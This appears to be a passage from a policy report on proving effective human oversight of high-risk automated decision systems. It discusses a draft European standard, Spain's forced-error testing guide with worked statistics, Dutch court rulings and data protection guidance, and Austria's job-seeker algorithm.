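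For remote biometric identification, the draft has clauses on technically preventing the use of unreviewed matches, on the review process and on the reviewers' independence and competence. Part 1 adds a clause on logging the people involved in the review. A log with two names doesn't show that the two people judged independently, which the independence clause could address. Suppose an assessor shows 200 false matches to two officers who each miss 10% of them. If they judge independently, they should both miss only about 2 of the same matches. If they both miss the same 15, either the second officer is copying the first or those 15 faces are unusually hard to tell apart. The assessor can find out which by repeating the test with the first officer's answers hidden from the second.

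The table below sorts the clauses by the kind of evidence their headings suggest. This sorting is an interpretation, and the full text might require more or less evidence.

| Clauses | Subject | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Risk scenarios, reaction time, overload, review of oversight assignments | Documents, although a timed trial could check the reaction time |
| 5.3 | Retrospective review, alerts, continuous monitoring | Documents before sale, operating records afterwards |
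| 5.4 | Measures left to deployers | Documents |
| 5.5.1 | Awareness of automation bias | Documents, such as a warning |
| 5.5.2 | Testing for automation bias | Tests, probably with people |
| 5.6 | Help with interpreting outputs, training material | Documents |
| 5.7 | Disregard, override, reverse, safe state | Tests of the software |
| 5.8 | Biometric review | Tests of the software, and documents on the reviewers |
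| 6 | Instructions for use, technical documentation | Documents |

### The clause on testing for automation bias

Clause 5.5.2, "Testing for automation bias", is the only clause with "testing" in its heading. The clauses before and after it start on the same page, so it takes up less than a page. That is enough space for a duty to test, but hardly enough for a detailed method.

A strong version of the clause would require the provider to compare users' decisions with and without the system's output, as in the recruiter trial. A weak version might let the provider ask users whether they know what automation bias is. People can define the bias and still follow a wrong score, so the weak version would test only whether they know the term. The heading fits both versions and doesn't specify who must run the test, how often, or what result counts as a pass.

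CEN-CENELEC's related draft standard on quality management defines verification as confirming through "objective evidence" that a product meets specified requirements. The evidence may come from tests, inspections or document reviews. If Part 3 uses the same definition, a requirement to "verify" an oversight measure would not by itself oblige anyone to test it with people.

The same draft defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. By this definition, a company that has trained every recruiter would also need evidence that it achieved the result it planned, which for human oversight is presumably that recruiters catch errors. The definition comes from a standard on management systems, but it would suit "effectively" in Article 14 well.

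### The international guidance

ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, are working on their own document. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) gives its title as "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems" and the closing date of the German enquiry as 16 February 2026. In July, Portail Qualité still listed the document as under development.

ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance on controlling and monitoring AI systems, as its title indicates, whereas Part 3 is meant to contain both requirements and guidance, according to the scope on BSI's website. An assessor can record a failure when a company doesn't meet a requirement, but not when it departs from guidance. The hiring company could still cite ISO/IEC 42105 in its technical file to explain its choices, and an expert witness might use it to describe good practice.

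The international text would not give the company a presumption of conformity, because only a European standard cited in the Official Journal can do that. Even if CEN and CENELEC adopted the text, the EU would not necessarily cite it. ETUC gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, which CEN and CENELEC planned to adopt as a European standard but did not intend to harmonise under the Act.

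### Checklists and experiments

The final version of Part 3 will have to combine items that an assessor can tick off with items that need measurement. In a position paper written before the draft of Part 3 existed, Langer, Lazar and Baum expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between simple checklists and experiments with the people who oversee the system.

The sample checklist has items taken almost directly from Article 14. The assessor confirms that the overseer knows about the tendency to trust the system too much, that she has had adequate training, and that there is a stop button. Anyone can check the button by pressing it. The other two items are harder to check, mostly because it is unclear what counts as "adequate", yet an assessor will usually confirm them from a certificate.

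Checklists of this kind are already in use. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026. Such checklists are cheap, people without research training can complete them, and a small company can use them to find out what it has to do. Langer, Lazar and Baum take this last advantage seriously, because small companies often have no compliance department and may avoid using AI if they cannot tell whether they comply.

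An assessor using a checklist can assume that oversight is effective without establishing it. Adding items doesn't solve this, because the list would never be complete. The assessor could ask about the overseer's skills, then the maximum length of her shift, then her breaks. But Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, since a company can always explain afterwards why its version was the best possible.

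In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while the assessor measures whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct them properly. The assessor can also compare several designs, such as different ways of explaining a score. Experiments give direct evidence of how well oversight works, but they require people who can plan and interpret such studies. The results may not carry over to other workplaces, and it is unclear whether a provider must repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff.

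The cost depends a great deal on how small an effect the assessor wants to detect. Let *p*₁ be the share of planted errors that recruiters catch without seeing the software's ranking, and *p*₂ the share they catch when they see it. By the usual statistical conventions (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of judgements on planted errors that each group must make is roughly

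*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the ranking lowers the catch rate from 80% to 50%, each group needs about 36 judgements, or 4 recruiters with ten planted errors each. If it lowers the rate only to 70%, each group needs about 290 judgements, or 29 recruiters. The real numbers might be twice as high, because a recruiter who misses one error is likely to miss others. Even so, a company could detect severe over-reliance with fewer than twenty recruiters. The objection about cost is much stronger against experiments that look for small differences between designs.

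The objection about context is harder to answer. Part 3 is not specific to any sector, so it has to suit both hiring software and systems that assess loan applications. A single required detection rate would make little sense, because errors differ in how hard they are to detect and how much harm they cause. Article 9 already requires providers to set their thresholds before testing, so the standard could add rules on how to choose and justify them.

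### Combining the two

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest supplementing the checklist with an experiment when the checklist's results are not clear enough. They present this as an obvious possibility but do not work out a procedure, and they say that finding a feasible combination is a task for the near future. Their paper reports no experiment, so it does not estimate how often ineffective oversight passes a checklist.

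I think unclear checklist results are the wrong trigger for an experiment, because ineffective oversight can still produce clear results. An employer can have trained recruiters, a manual that contains the warning and a button that works, yet the recruiters follow the ranking anyway. An assessor who orders an experiment only when the results are unclear would never test this employer, but would test a disorganised one with missing certificates, whose recruiters might be excellent.

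It would be better to use each method for what it can establish. The assessor could begin with the documents and stop there if they show a plain failure, such as recruiters having no authority to change a result. Otherwise, she could go on to test the software's controls. She would still need a test with people, however good the documents look, to assess human abilities such as noticing errors and resisting a wrong recommendation. The checklist would still save money, because nobody would run an experiment on a system that had already failed.

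To apply this, the assessor would need a set of cases with known answers and with errors like those the software really makes. The provider is the obvious source because it knows the software's weak points best, but it also has a reason to choose easy cases. The participants would need experience similar to that of the deployer's staff and would have to work at a realistic speed. The pass mark would have to account for both the errors participants miss and the correct outputs they wrongly override.

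Finally, she would need expertise that product assessors often lack. Langer, Lazar and Baum argue that specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, whom a small software company is unlikely to employ, should conduct and interpret the tests. They also suggest that oversight requirements may have to draw on analyses that pool the results of many studies. If such an analysis showed that hiding the ranking until the recruiter has formed an opinion reliably reduces over-reliance, a small company could adopt that design and run only a modest trial to check that it works in its own product.

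Providers of hiring software assess themselves, so the suggestion as it stands would also let them decide whether their own checklist results were clear enough. If clause 5.5.2 required testing with people regardless of the documentation, providers would no longer make that decision.

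## Spain's guide and its test with deliberate errors

A guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, already describes a method companies can use to test their reviewers before the European standard is final. The company has the software produce some wrong outputs on purpose and checks how many its staff catch.

The guide, revised on 10 December 2025, is one of 16 on the AI Act. According to AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Spanish government department published them with AESIA and other supervisory authorities. The guides came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which regulators help companies prepare AI systems for new rules. In the manual for its checklists, AESIA (2025) describes the sandbox as a "theoretical testing environment" that offered training and advice and included a simulated conformity assessment, a more modest exercise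 than observing real caseworkers using real software.

When the guides came out, AESIA (2025) announced that the sandbox had tested requirements on human oversight. But AESIA listed them among the "governance and documentation requirements" and put error rates in a separate group, under technical performance. The guide contains no results from anyone who has tried the test with deliberate errors.

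The guide is voluntary, and following it gives companies no presumption of conformity, but it shows what evidence one of the future supervisors considers useful. It may also have influence outside Spain, since a European Commission working group will use the Spanish guides as a basis for European ones, according to AESIA's *Resources for using AI* (2025). AESIA also promised to update the guides once the EU had adopted the amendments to the AI Act. The EU adopted them in July 2026.

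### Two invented systems

AESIA explains its advice with two examples, which it says do not come from real experience. In the first, a public body uses software to propose how much aid a family should receive. An official looks at the family's income and circumstances and sets the final amount. In the second, software attached to an insulin pump proposes a patient's next dose from blood measurements. A doctor approves or adjusts the dose before the patient fills the pump.

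In both examples a person approves each proposal before it takes effect, which is called "human in the loop". In the alternative, "human on the loop", the system acts first and a person can reverse the result later. AESIA does not particularly recommend this for high-risk systems, because some harm to people's rights is difficult to undo.

This is sensible for an insulin dose, but AESIA usually recommends individual approval for high-risk systems even when the volume is high, while acknowledging that people often cannot review that many actions. The guide sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle. An official who has to get through 80 families by five o'clock formally oversees every decision, even if she approves most of them unread.

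### How the forced-error mode works

The "forced error" mode is a function of the software that makes it give wrong outputs on purpose. The test has five steps:

1. The provider builds the mode into the system, in such a way that nobody can switch it on outside a test environment.
2. The deployer prepares a test environment with data and cases like those in real use.
3. The deployer switches the mode on, and the software produces some wrong outputs.
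4. The reviewer has to notice each wrong output, mark it as wrong and enter the right one.
5. The deployer analyses the responses to judge whether its reviewers can supervise the system.

The deployer runs the test before the system goes into use and again as part of staff training. The mode is optional even within this non-binding guide. In the Spanish original, AESIA writes that the system "podrá incluir" (may include) it.

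AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because using it in live work could cause a real error. This is plainly right for the insulin pump, since a doctor who missed the planted error would send a dangerous dose to a patient. The restriction also covers the aid office, where the reason is less convincing. The office could add an invented family's application to the normal queue to see how officials work on an ordinary day, then withdraw it before anyone paid out.

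An official who senses that a proposed amount is too low but replaces it with another wrong amount does not pass step 4. It would be useful to count noticed errors separately from corrected ones, because the first count mainly reflects attention and the second knowledge of the rules.

The result also depends on which errors the provider builds in. In AESIA's pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose even though it has identified the patient's abnormal blood values. A doctor can catch this by comparing the dose with the values. But at the start of the guide, AESIA explains the need for oversight with a different accident, in which a faulty device measures the blood wrongly and the system calculates the dose from that measurement. The dose would then match the values, so a doctor who passed the first test could easily miss the error. The doctor would need some other sign, such as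 a reading that does not fit the patient's recent history. A provider should therefore include both kinds of error.

A low score can have two causes, since a doctor may approve a wrong dose because she trusts the software too much or because she does not know the right dose. AESIA offers the mode as a measure against automation bias, which is only the first of these. The deployer can tell them apart by giving the same cases to other doctors without the software's proposal. The Spanish test does not include this comparison, though clause 5.5.2 of the draft European standard might eventually require it.

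### Evaluating training and recording both actions

AESIA also recommends that companies evaluate their training to make sure people have absorbed it. This would improve the evidence, since an attendance certificate would not be enough. For the insulin pump, the recommendation means a continuing programme for doctors, technicians and patients, with special attention whenever the provider changes the data or the model.

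A company could still meet this recommendation with a written quiz, but the forced-error test is much better evidence of what a doctor does at the screen. It also makes sense to repeat the test after each major update, because the new version may make errors the doctor hasn't learned to spot.

The guide's second recommendation is that the system record both what it proposed or did and what the person finally did in every case. Anyone with these records can calculate the change rate and find the cases in which an official departed from the system's output. The guide does not recommend recording the reason for a change or the time spent on the case, so a company would have to decide to log those itself.

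### The list of 32 documents

Near the end of the guide, AESIA includes a table of 32 documents, sorted by group, that can help a company prepare the technical documentation the AI Act requires.

| Items | Subject | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | Design of the system | For each of eight subjects, the deployer's requirements and the provider's manuals |
| 17–24 | The screen for monitoring the system | The provider's user manuals, one for each of the same eight subjects |
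| 25–27 | Governance | The provider's and the deployer's governance models, with a special procedure for biometric identification |
| 28 | Forced error | The provider's manuals describing the function |
| 29–32 | Level of human control | The deployer's choice of level and its procedure, and the provider's manuals on intervening and stopping |

The eight subjects are risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These are separate requirements of the Act, so only the last eight documents are specifically about human oversight. Of the 32 items, 19 are manuals, eight are statements of requirements, and five describe governance or the chosen level of human control.

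All of this is documentary evidence. Some of it is useful, since an inspector can learn from items 29 and 30 whether officials are supposed to approve each award or only check a few afterwards. But a company could produce every document even if no reviewer had ever looked at a case.

Item 28 consists of manuals that describe the forced-error function, but no item on the list records the results of using it. The provider writes the manuals, while the deployer runs the test and has no document in which to report the results. An aid office whose officials caught 5 of 40 errors would have the same file as one whose officials caught 38.

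AESIA's separate guide on technical documentation partly fills this gap. It requires the provider to include in the technical file any metric for monitoring a technical measure. The file must also contain test records with the date, the data and system versions, the results and the signatures of those responsible. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be an obvious metric, and on that reading the results belong in the file.

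This argument has two limits. The human oversight guide sets no metric, pass mark or minimum number of errors for the forced-error mode, so a provider can describe the function without giving any figures. The lawyer Valín (2026) points out in *AESIA's Guides To Support Compliance With The European Artificial Intelligence Act* that the documentation guide is only for providers. They must complete the file before they put the system on the market, so it has no place for the results when an aid office buys the software and tests its officials three months later. Adding a 33rd item for the deployer's dated and signed test results would solve this problem with almost no extra work.

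### The self-assessment questionnaire

Companies can check their own progress with a set of Excel files, one for each of 12 requirements, including human oversight. According to AESIA's manual, all 12 files have the same structure. For each measure in the relevant guide, the company records how difficult the measure seems (high, medium or low) and its "maturity level", which ranges from "not documented or implemented" to "documented and implemented". There are also options for work in progress and for measures the company considers unnecessary.

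The manual does not describe a field for the result of a test. A provider that has built the forced-error mode and written its manual could reasonably choose "documented and implemented" even if no one has ever switched the mode on. An office that ran the test and did badly could reasonably choose the same answer, because the scale rates whether a measure exists, not how well it works.

Each measure also comes with guiding questions to help the company decide whether it already complies. These could include a question about test results, but they are on an information sheet, and companies enter answers only on the other sheets. A company has room to add test results only when it proposes its own measure, because it can then name a file that describes the measure in detail. In the sandbox, the government department then assessed whether the measure was suitable. A company could use the file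 to submit a better test of its own design, though the file is meant to explain the measure rather than report a score.

AESIA designed the questionnaire to help companies find out what they still have to do and plan the work, and it seems well suited to that. It was not meant to be an audit and does not work as one. The danger is that a company later shows an inspector a column of "documented and implemented" entries as proof that its oversight works.

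### A hypothetical test: 34 errors out of 40

Suppose the aid office runs the forced-error test with four officials. Each reviews 50 applications, and the software's proposal is wrong in 10 of them, so the test contains 40 planted errors and 160 correct proposals. The office decided beforehand that its officials should catch at least 80% of the errors. They catch 34, or 85%, and the manager reports a pass.

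With only 40 planted errors, luck has a large influence on the score. The 95% confidence interval for the officials' 85% catch rate runs from about 71% to 93% (by Wilson's method), so the true rate could be well below 80%. Officials who catch 75% of errors in the long run would still score 34 or better about one time in ten. To bring the lower end of the interval above 80%, the officials would have had to catch 37 of the 40 errors, or keep catching 85% in a test with about 250.

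The manager can report that the officials caught 34 of the 40 errors, far more than the 5 or 10 she may have feared, but she cannot claim to have shown that they catch at least 80% of errors.

The total may also hide large differences between people. Suppose each of the four officials was given ten errors, and they caught 10, 10, 9 and 5. Families whose applications go to the fourth official would get much weaker protection than the average suggests. Ten errors are too few for a firm judgement about her, but her result is a good reason to test her again and look at her workload.

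#### Correct cases

If all four officials marked every proposal as wrong, they would notice all 40 errors. The office therefore also has to count false alarms, which are correct proposals that officials change. If they changed 8 of the 160 correct proposals, the false alarm rate would be 5%.

In daily work, correct proposals are far more common than in the test. If the software is wrong in 40 of every 1,000 applications, officials who perform as they did in the test will correct 34 errors and miss 6. They will also wrongly change 48 (5%) of the 960 correct proposals. Families will receive 54 wrong decisions, compared with 40 if the office had accepted every proposal.

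| Per 1,000 applications | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors that remain | 40 | 6 |
| Correct proposals that officials spoil | 0 | 48 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 40 | 54 |

At this error rate, the review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if officials wrongly change fewer than 34 of the 960 correct proposals, or about 3.5%. The test cannot show whether they do, because the 95% interval for 8 false alarms out of 160 runs from about 2.6% to 9.6%. Review could still be worthwhile if the 34 corrections saved families from losing all their aid and the 48 new mistakes each involved only a few euros, so the office should record the size of each error as well as the number. AESIA's guide mentions only responses to the deliberate errors, so a deployer that followed it exactly would miss the 8 false alarms.

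#### Knowing about the test

The mode works only in a test environment, so the officials will usually know they are being tested. They may read the income statements more carefully than they would on a busy day. They will probably also expect errors, and after finding two or three they have good reason to look for more. One proposal in five is wrong in the test, compared with one in 25 in daily work, where an official who has just approved 30 correct proposals in a row may stop looking for errors.

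The office can make the test more realistic by using the normal screen, imposing the normal daily quota and planting errors at their real frequency. But at an error rate of 4%, the officials would have to review 1,000 test applications instead of 200 to encounter 40 errors.

An easier check is to compare the test results with the log that AESIA recommends, which records both the software's proposal and the official's decision. If the software is wrong in 4% of real cases but officials change only 1% of its proposals, they are catching at most a quarter of the errors, however well they did in the test.

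## The Dutch ride-hailing judgments and the guidance of the Dutch data protection authority

A company that tests its reviewers with deliberate errors has results to show if a dispute arises. In the Dutch ride-hailing cases, the drivers complained first, and the companies then had to explain what their staff had done.

### The Uber and Ola cases

Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. The drivers argued in the Amsterdam courts that software had made these decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. According to most accounts, the district court accepted this in March 2021, but the court of appeal disagreed in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic.

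If those accounts are right, the courts differed mainly over how much a company's description of its own review can prove. Such a description is documentary evidence, and it can be truthful without showing whether employees ever cleared a driver whom the software had flagged.

Under the appeal court's approach, the company loses if the evidence does not settle that question. This fits the GDPR's accountability principle. A driver whose account has been closed cannot find out who opened his file or how long they spent on it.

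Suppose the software flags a driver for accepting trips and then cancelling them to collect the fee. He may be cheating, or his phone may keep losing its connection in an underground car park. The company could show that an employee checked the connection data and asked the driver for an explanation, and that staff had cleared 60 of the last 500 drivers the software flagged. Both facts would be evidence that employees had actual influence on the result, though neither would prove that this driver committed fraud.

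The court of appeal decided a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) later cited both judgments in its advice to the government on automated selection, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), to explain when a decision affects someone seriously enough to fall under Article 22. Some of the companies' automated decisions influenced how much work, and therefore income, a driver received. Others amounted to serious accusations that could lead to a report to the regulator or the loss of a taxi licence. Another factor was that the decisions followed one another, each with financial consequences.

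The authority infers from the judgments that even a decision in the driver's favour can fall under Article 22, because the test is whether that kind of decision could affect people significantly. A company therefore gains little by showing that one driver lost only a few euros. If that kind of decision could have significant effects and none of the exceptions applies, the company's defence depends on proving that a person really took part.

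### The four parts of the guidance

The authority has also written guidance for organisations on "meaningful human intervention", its term for what this report calls meaningful human involvement. It published a draft in March 2025, took comments until 6 April and issued the final version in July. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents the final version as a set of practical tools.

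The draft's four parts cover people, technology and design, process, and governance. The final version kept them, according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, an annex to a letter of February 2026. Each part of the draft consists of explanations and questions. The authority warns that these are not a checklist, because which ones apply depends on the context, and it sets no pass marks. The table sorts some of the draft's questions and suggestions by the evidence they would produce.

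| Part | What an organisation could document | What it could monitor or test |
|---|---|---|
| People | The factors reviewers should consider, and their grounds for departing from the output | Whether they decide differently before they see the output |
| Technology and design | What the screen shows, and in what order | How reviewers respond to cases the algorithm did not select |
| Process | When reviewers step in, and how they can override the output | Time per case, decisions per day, how often they override |
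| Governance | Policy, impact assessment, training | Planted errors, complaints and objections |

The part on people covers what reviewers can consider that the software cannot. In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. If reviewers are not free to judge what else is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated. An inspector could check this without statistics by asking whether reviewers can look up a worker's appointments and whether they ever do.

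The draft also addresses whose interests reviewers serve. In its insurance example, an intermediary tells reviewers that decisions should not favour policyholders too often. An email giving that instruction would be strong evidence against the organisation, because it would show that reviewers were pressured not to use their formal authority.

Reviewers should know enough to make the decision themselves and have at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. When no single person has both kinds of knowledge, as can happen in medicine, the draft suggests a team in which the specialists who decide work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm.

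The part on technology and design covers how a screen can steer people. A risk score in red suggests fraud before the reviewer has read anything, while a score of 0.5 with no explanation gives her almost no information. The draft recommends going through the process with a reviewer to see what is in front of her when she decides. An inspector could do the same in an afternoon, though watching a reviewer won't show how she works when nobody is watching.

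To keep reviewers alert, an organisation can add files to the queue on randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. These files can also be used to test the reviewers. Suppose a fraud team receives 160 selected files and 40 random ones, with nothing on screen to distinguish them. The team reports irregularities in 20 of the random files, but experienced colleagues later find real irregularities in only 2. The reviewers evidently tend to report fraud in whatever files they receive. The organisation would not have learned this from the 160 selected files alone, because a high rate of reported fraud there might mean that the algorithm works well.

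The process part covers reviewers' working conditions. Reviewers need enough time, but the draft sets no minimum because this depends on the decision. It suggests going through the process several times with reviewers, using invented data if necessary, to estimate how long they typically take. An organisation could then compare the estimate with its targets. For example, if a careful review takes 12 minutes and the daily target is 60 files in eight hours, reviewers have only 8 minutes per file, and training can't make up for the missing time.

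A reviewer can also lack authority in practice for equally mundane reasons. In another example, a manager receives an automated warning about an employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but he has never received instructions on how to change anything in the system. An auditor who read only documents would probably accept his job description as evidence that he had the authority to correct the error.

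On governance, the draft advises organisations to write down their policy and, as the Article 29 Working Party already recommended, record the human involvement in their data protection impact assessment. It also advises them to test the algorithm with reviewers before using it, to find out how long reviewers need, what knowledge they lack and which factors they think the algorithm ignores. The impact assessment can then include the test results as well as the organisation's plans.

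Training should enable reviewers to justify accepting or rejecting an output. The draft lists questions that could test their knowledge, such as how the output changes if certain variables change and how often the algorithm makes mistakes. The answers wouldn't show what reviewers do when they are busy.

Once the system is running, the organisation can plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, track how often reviewers override the system, and give them feedback on their accuracy. It should also count complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. Because these come from outside the organisation, managers cannot easily make them look better, but people who never learn that an algorithm was involved are unlikely to complain about it.

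The draft acknowledges that monitoring can itself discourage reviewers from openly questioning an algorithm, so an organisation that logs every override to prove that its reviewers are independent may make them less independent. The draft advises organisations to take care over how they monitor reviewers and explain the monitoring to them, and to make sure that reviewers can reject an output without fear of punishment. It still expects organisations to assess the quality of the reviewers' work.

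### Objections in the consultation

Public bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics responded to the draft. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises their comments without naming who made them. Many of the comments were requests for clarity about what counts as a "decision", when a decision affects someone significantly and what legal status the guidance would have. Some respondents also asked about the human intervention that people can request after a fully automated decision, which the draft mentioned but was not written to cover.

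The most radical objection was that meaningful intervention is impossible if nobody can explain the data and the algorithm in terms people understand, as with machine learning systems that look for complex patterns. If so, no evidence, including training records and override rates, could show that human intervention in such a system is meaningful. The draft is less strict, saying that meaningful intervention is generally easy to organise for algorithms that follow fixed rules, and that machine learning can cause problems, though techniques for explaining its results are being developed.

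Other respondents warned that organisations might blame individual reviewers for errors that result from much broader choices, and that the presence of reviewers could make a system look legitimate while leaving nobody answerable for it. The draft had already said that responsibility should not lie with the reviewer alone, but respondents wanted a more explicit division of roles. One suggested that larger organisations should name a senior person responsible for the whole process and train managers as well as reviewers.

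Some respondents thought people should step in earlier, and that the algorithm should not give a reviewer a finished decision. The draft agrees that merely checking an output is less meaningful, but accepts that a thorough analysis just before the final decision can be enough. A reviewer who assesses parts of the case herself gives an auditor more evidence, because she leaves notes and intermediate judgements, while one who sees only finished decisions leaves little except approvals and overrides.

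Respondents pointed out that automation bias can be selective, so that a reviewer follows the algorithm for one group of people and relies on their own judgement for another. The overall override rate would not show this. Suppose reviewers override 10% of recommendations overall, but 18% for applicants with Dutch surnames and 2% for an equally large group with foreign surnames. The algorithm may make more mistakes about the first group, but the organisation should check whether that explains the difference.

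Respondents also distinguished errors of commission, in which a reviewer follows a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A test that plants only false alarms measures only errors of commission. To measure errors of omission, the organisation would also have to plant problem cases that the algorithm appears to have passed as normal.

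Another proposal was to let reviewers record their disagreement with an algorithm. In offices like the Polish employment services, reviewers who noticed an error but let it pass could then at least document it, if they trusted the organisation not to use the record against them.

The authority's correspondence with the Dutch tax administration gives the clearest signs of its final position. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), which accompanied a letter of 8 August 2025, cites the final guidance. It applies the same test of meaningfulness to intervention before a partly automated decision and to intervention after a fully automated one, which answers one of the respondents' questions. Reviewers must understand at least in outline how a tool selects cases, so the authority has not ruled out all complex systems. The guidance is an aid rather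 than a law, but the authority relies on it when it tells a public body what to prove.

### When a later check of a tax return counts

The correspondence arose from the 2024 advice. The Dutch government had asked whether it needed new legislation for the automated handling of tax returns. The advice is also relevant to benefit claims and other government decisions that start with automated selection. The authority did not investigate what officials were doing, so the advice explains the law and makes no finding that anyone broke it.

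The tax administration's software checks every income tax return against a set of selection rules. If a return matches none of them, the software issues the assessment automatically. If it matches one, the return can go to an official for a manual check. Many of the rules rest on general assumptions, for example that people who have just bought their first home often make mistakes. The authority considers this to be profiling of everyone who files a return. If the software labels 1% of returns as risky, it has also profiled the other 99% as low risk.

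According to the authority, an official must step in after the software has made its selection and before that selection has serious consequences for the taxpayer. The official must be able to judge whether the selection was justified in the individual case, which requires knowing how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision. The tax administration must also be able to account for this, so that the taxpayer can challenge the selection in court.

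| What happens to the return | Position under Article 22 |
|---|---|
| No rule applies, and the software issues the assessment | Solely automated, but Dutch law allows it because the amount follows from the facts in the return and not from a profile |
| A rule applies, and an official checks the return before the assessment | Outside Article 22 if the check is meaningful |
| The software automatically stores or shares the risk label for other purposes | Likely to be a significant effect with no human involvement, and unlawful without specific legislation |

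In the middle case, the official at least checks whether the assumption behind the selection is true of this taxpayer. She might compare a first-time buyer's mortgage interest with the bank's figures and find that he made no mistake. This check removes the particular risk of profiling, that a generalisation determines the outcome of an individual case. If she finds a different error, she can correct it, because the correction then results from the facts, not the profile.

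An inspector could check the case file, which would need to contain the reason a tax return was selected and a note of what the official did to check that reason. If the software only flags the return as needing attention, the official may examine it thoroughly without ever testing the assumption behind its selection. The authority explicitly does not count handling as meaningful when the official does not know precisely how the selection rule works. In 2025, however, it asked only for an understanding "in outline", which is easier to achieve and probably more realistic for a tool with over 100 rules.

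A manual check does not undo consequences that have already occurred. If the software in effect decides on its own that inspectors will visit someone's home, and the official does not know how the selection rule works, the decision is still automated. An extra check of a tax return is normally just a nuisance, but selection in one year may lead to selection in the next, and then to a full examination each time. Repeated selection may therefore affect the taxpayer significantly, even if a conscientious official handled every return.

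In August 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explicitly rejected the view that a public body can profile people freely as long as someone looks at the case afterwards. An official who reconsiders an assessment after an objection may correct it, but the original decision was still not made by a human.

Public bodies may use automated risk selection without specific legislation, according to the advice, if they meet five conditions:

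1. They have investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it.
2. They check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
3. Consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement.
4. The selection has no other significant effects automatically.
5. The people concerned can find out about the selection.

This permission was controversial. In the questions and answers published as Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2025), a member of parliament asked ministers about a report that public bodies may profile people for risk without specific legislation.

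### Proof for more than 100 selection tools

In March 2025 the authority asked the tax administration how it used its selection tools. The tax administration had more than 100, the oldest from the mid-1990s. According to its answers, over three quarters involved human intervention, nearly 15% did not, and for a small number nobody knew whether they did.

The authority did not accept the figure of three quarters as proof and told the tax administration to assess, and if necessary investigate, whether the human intervention was meaningful. According to an internal finance ministry note, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025), the concern is that meaningful intervention is not always present, or that the tax administration has not yet been able to substantiate it. Most accounts attribute a similar approach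 to the court of appeal in the Uber case, except that the authority asked for better evidence before deciding whether anyone had broken the law.

The tax administration had carried out a data protection impact assessment for fewer than 10% of the tools. For more than 80%, it either had done none and had no plans for one, or did not know, so the recommended record of human involvement probably did not exist for most tools. Some tools had undergone other privacy checks, but these did not always cover the whole process.

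In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore asked for a plan to test all the tools against the law. The accompanying explanation uses largely the same criteria for meaningful human involvement as the Article 29 Working Party, but the authority adds that time pressure or a confusing system can be enough to make a decision solely automated even when a person is involved.

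The tax administration's plan, delivered on 1 December 2025, proposed to examine each tool at the level of its individual rules, the tool as a whole and the process around it. In *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called the plan a solid basis for improvement but questioned its definition of meaningful human involvement. The definition relied heavily on whether an official can judge that the selection was justified, a phrase that comes almost word for word from the authority's own 2024 advice. By 2026 the authority wanted the definition to also reflect how the organisation arranges the work, including training, access to data and the power to change the result.

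The authority expects the tests to show, for each tool, whether a human is involved, whether that involvement is meaningful, and whether significant consequences can occur before the human steps in. Its letters do not require planted errors or set a minimum rate at which officials must catch mistakes. The tax administration could therefore meet the request largely with process descriptions, training material and case files, even though the authority's guidance suggests mystery shopping.

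A central team at the tax administration will sample the answers to check whether different departments answer and weigh the questions in the same way. This should catch a department that calls every approval "meaningful", but it could miss a mistake that departments share. The authority will also do its own follow-up checks and wants monthly reports that include the results for individual tools.

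The tax administration aims to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and to fix any defects afterwards. The authority has warned that delays, including in making the necessary changes, may lead to heavier enforcement.

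## Austria's job-seeker algorithm: whether instructions and training are enough

Austria's courts had to judge the human oversight of a system before anyone was required to use it. The public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), planned to make the software compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. The resulting court case lasted five years. The AMS defended its human oversight mainly with documents showing that it had instructed and trained its advisers to make up their own minds.

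### How the system sorted job-seekers

The AMS had been developing the system, called AMAS, since 2016. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's supreme administrative court, the software estimates how likely a job-seeker is to be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It uses ten items of data, including age group, gender, education, health limitations, caring duties and the regional labour market. It then puts the person in a group with high, medium or low chances.

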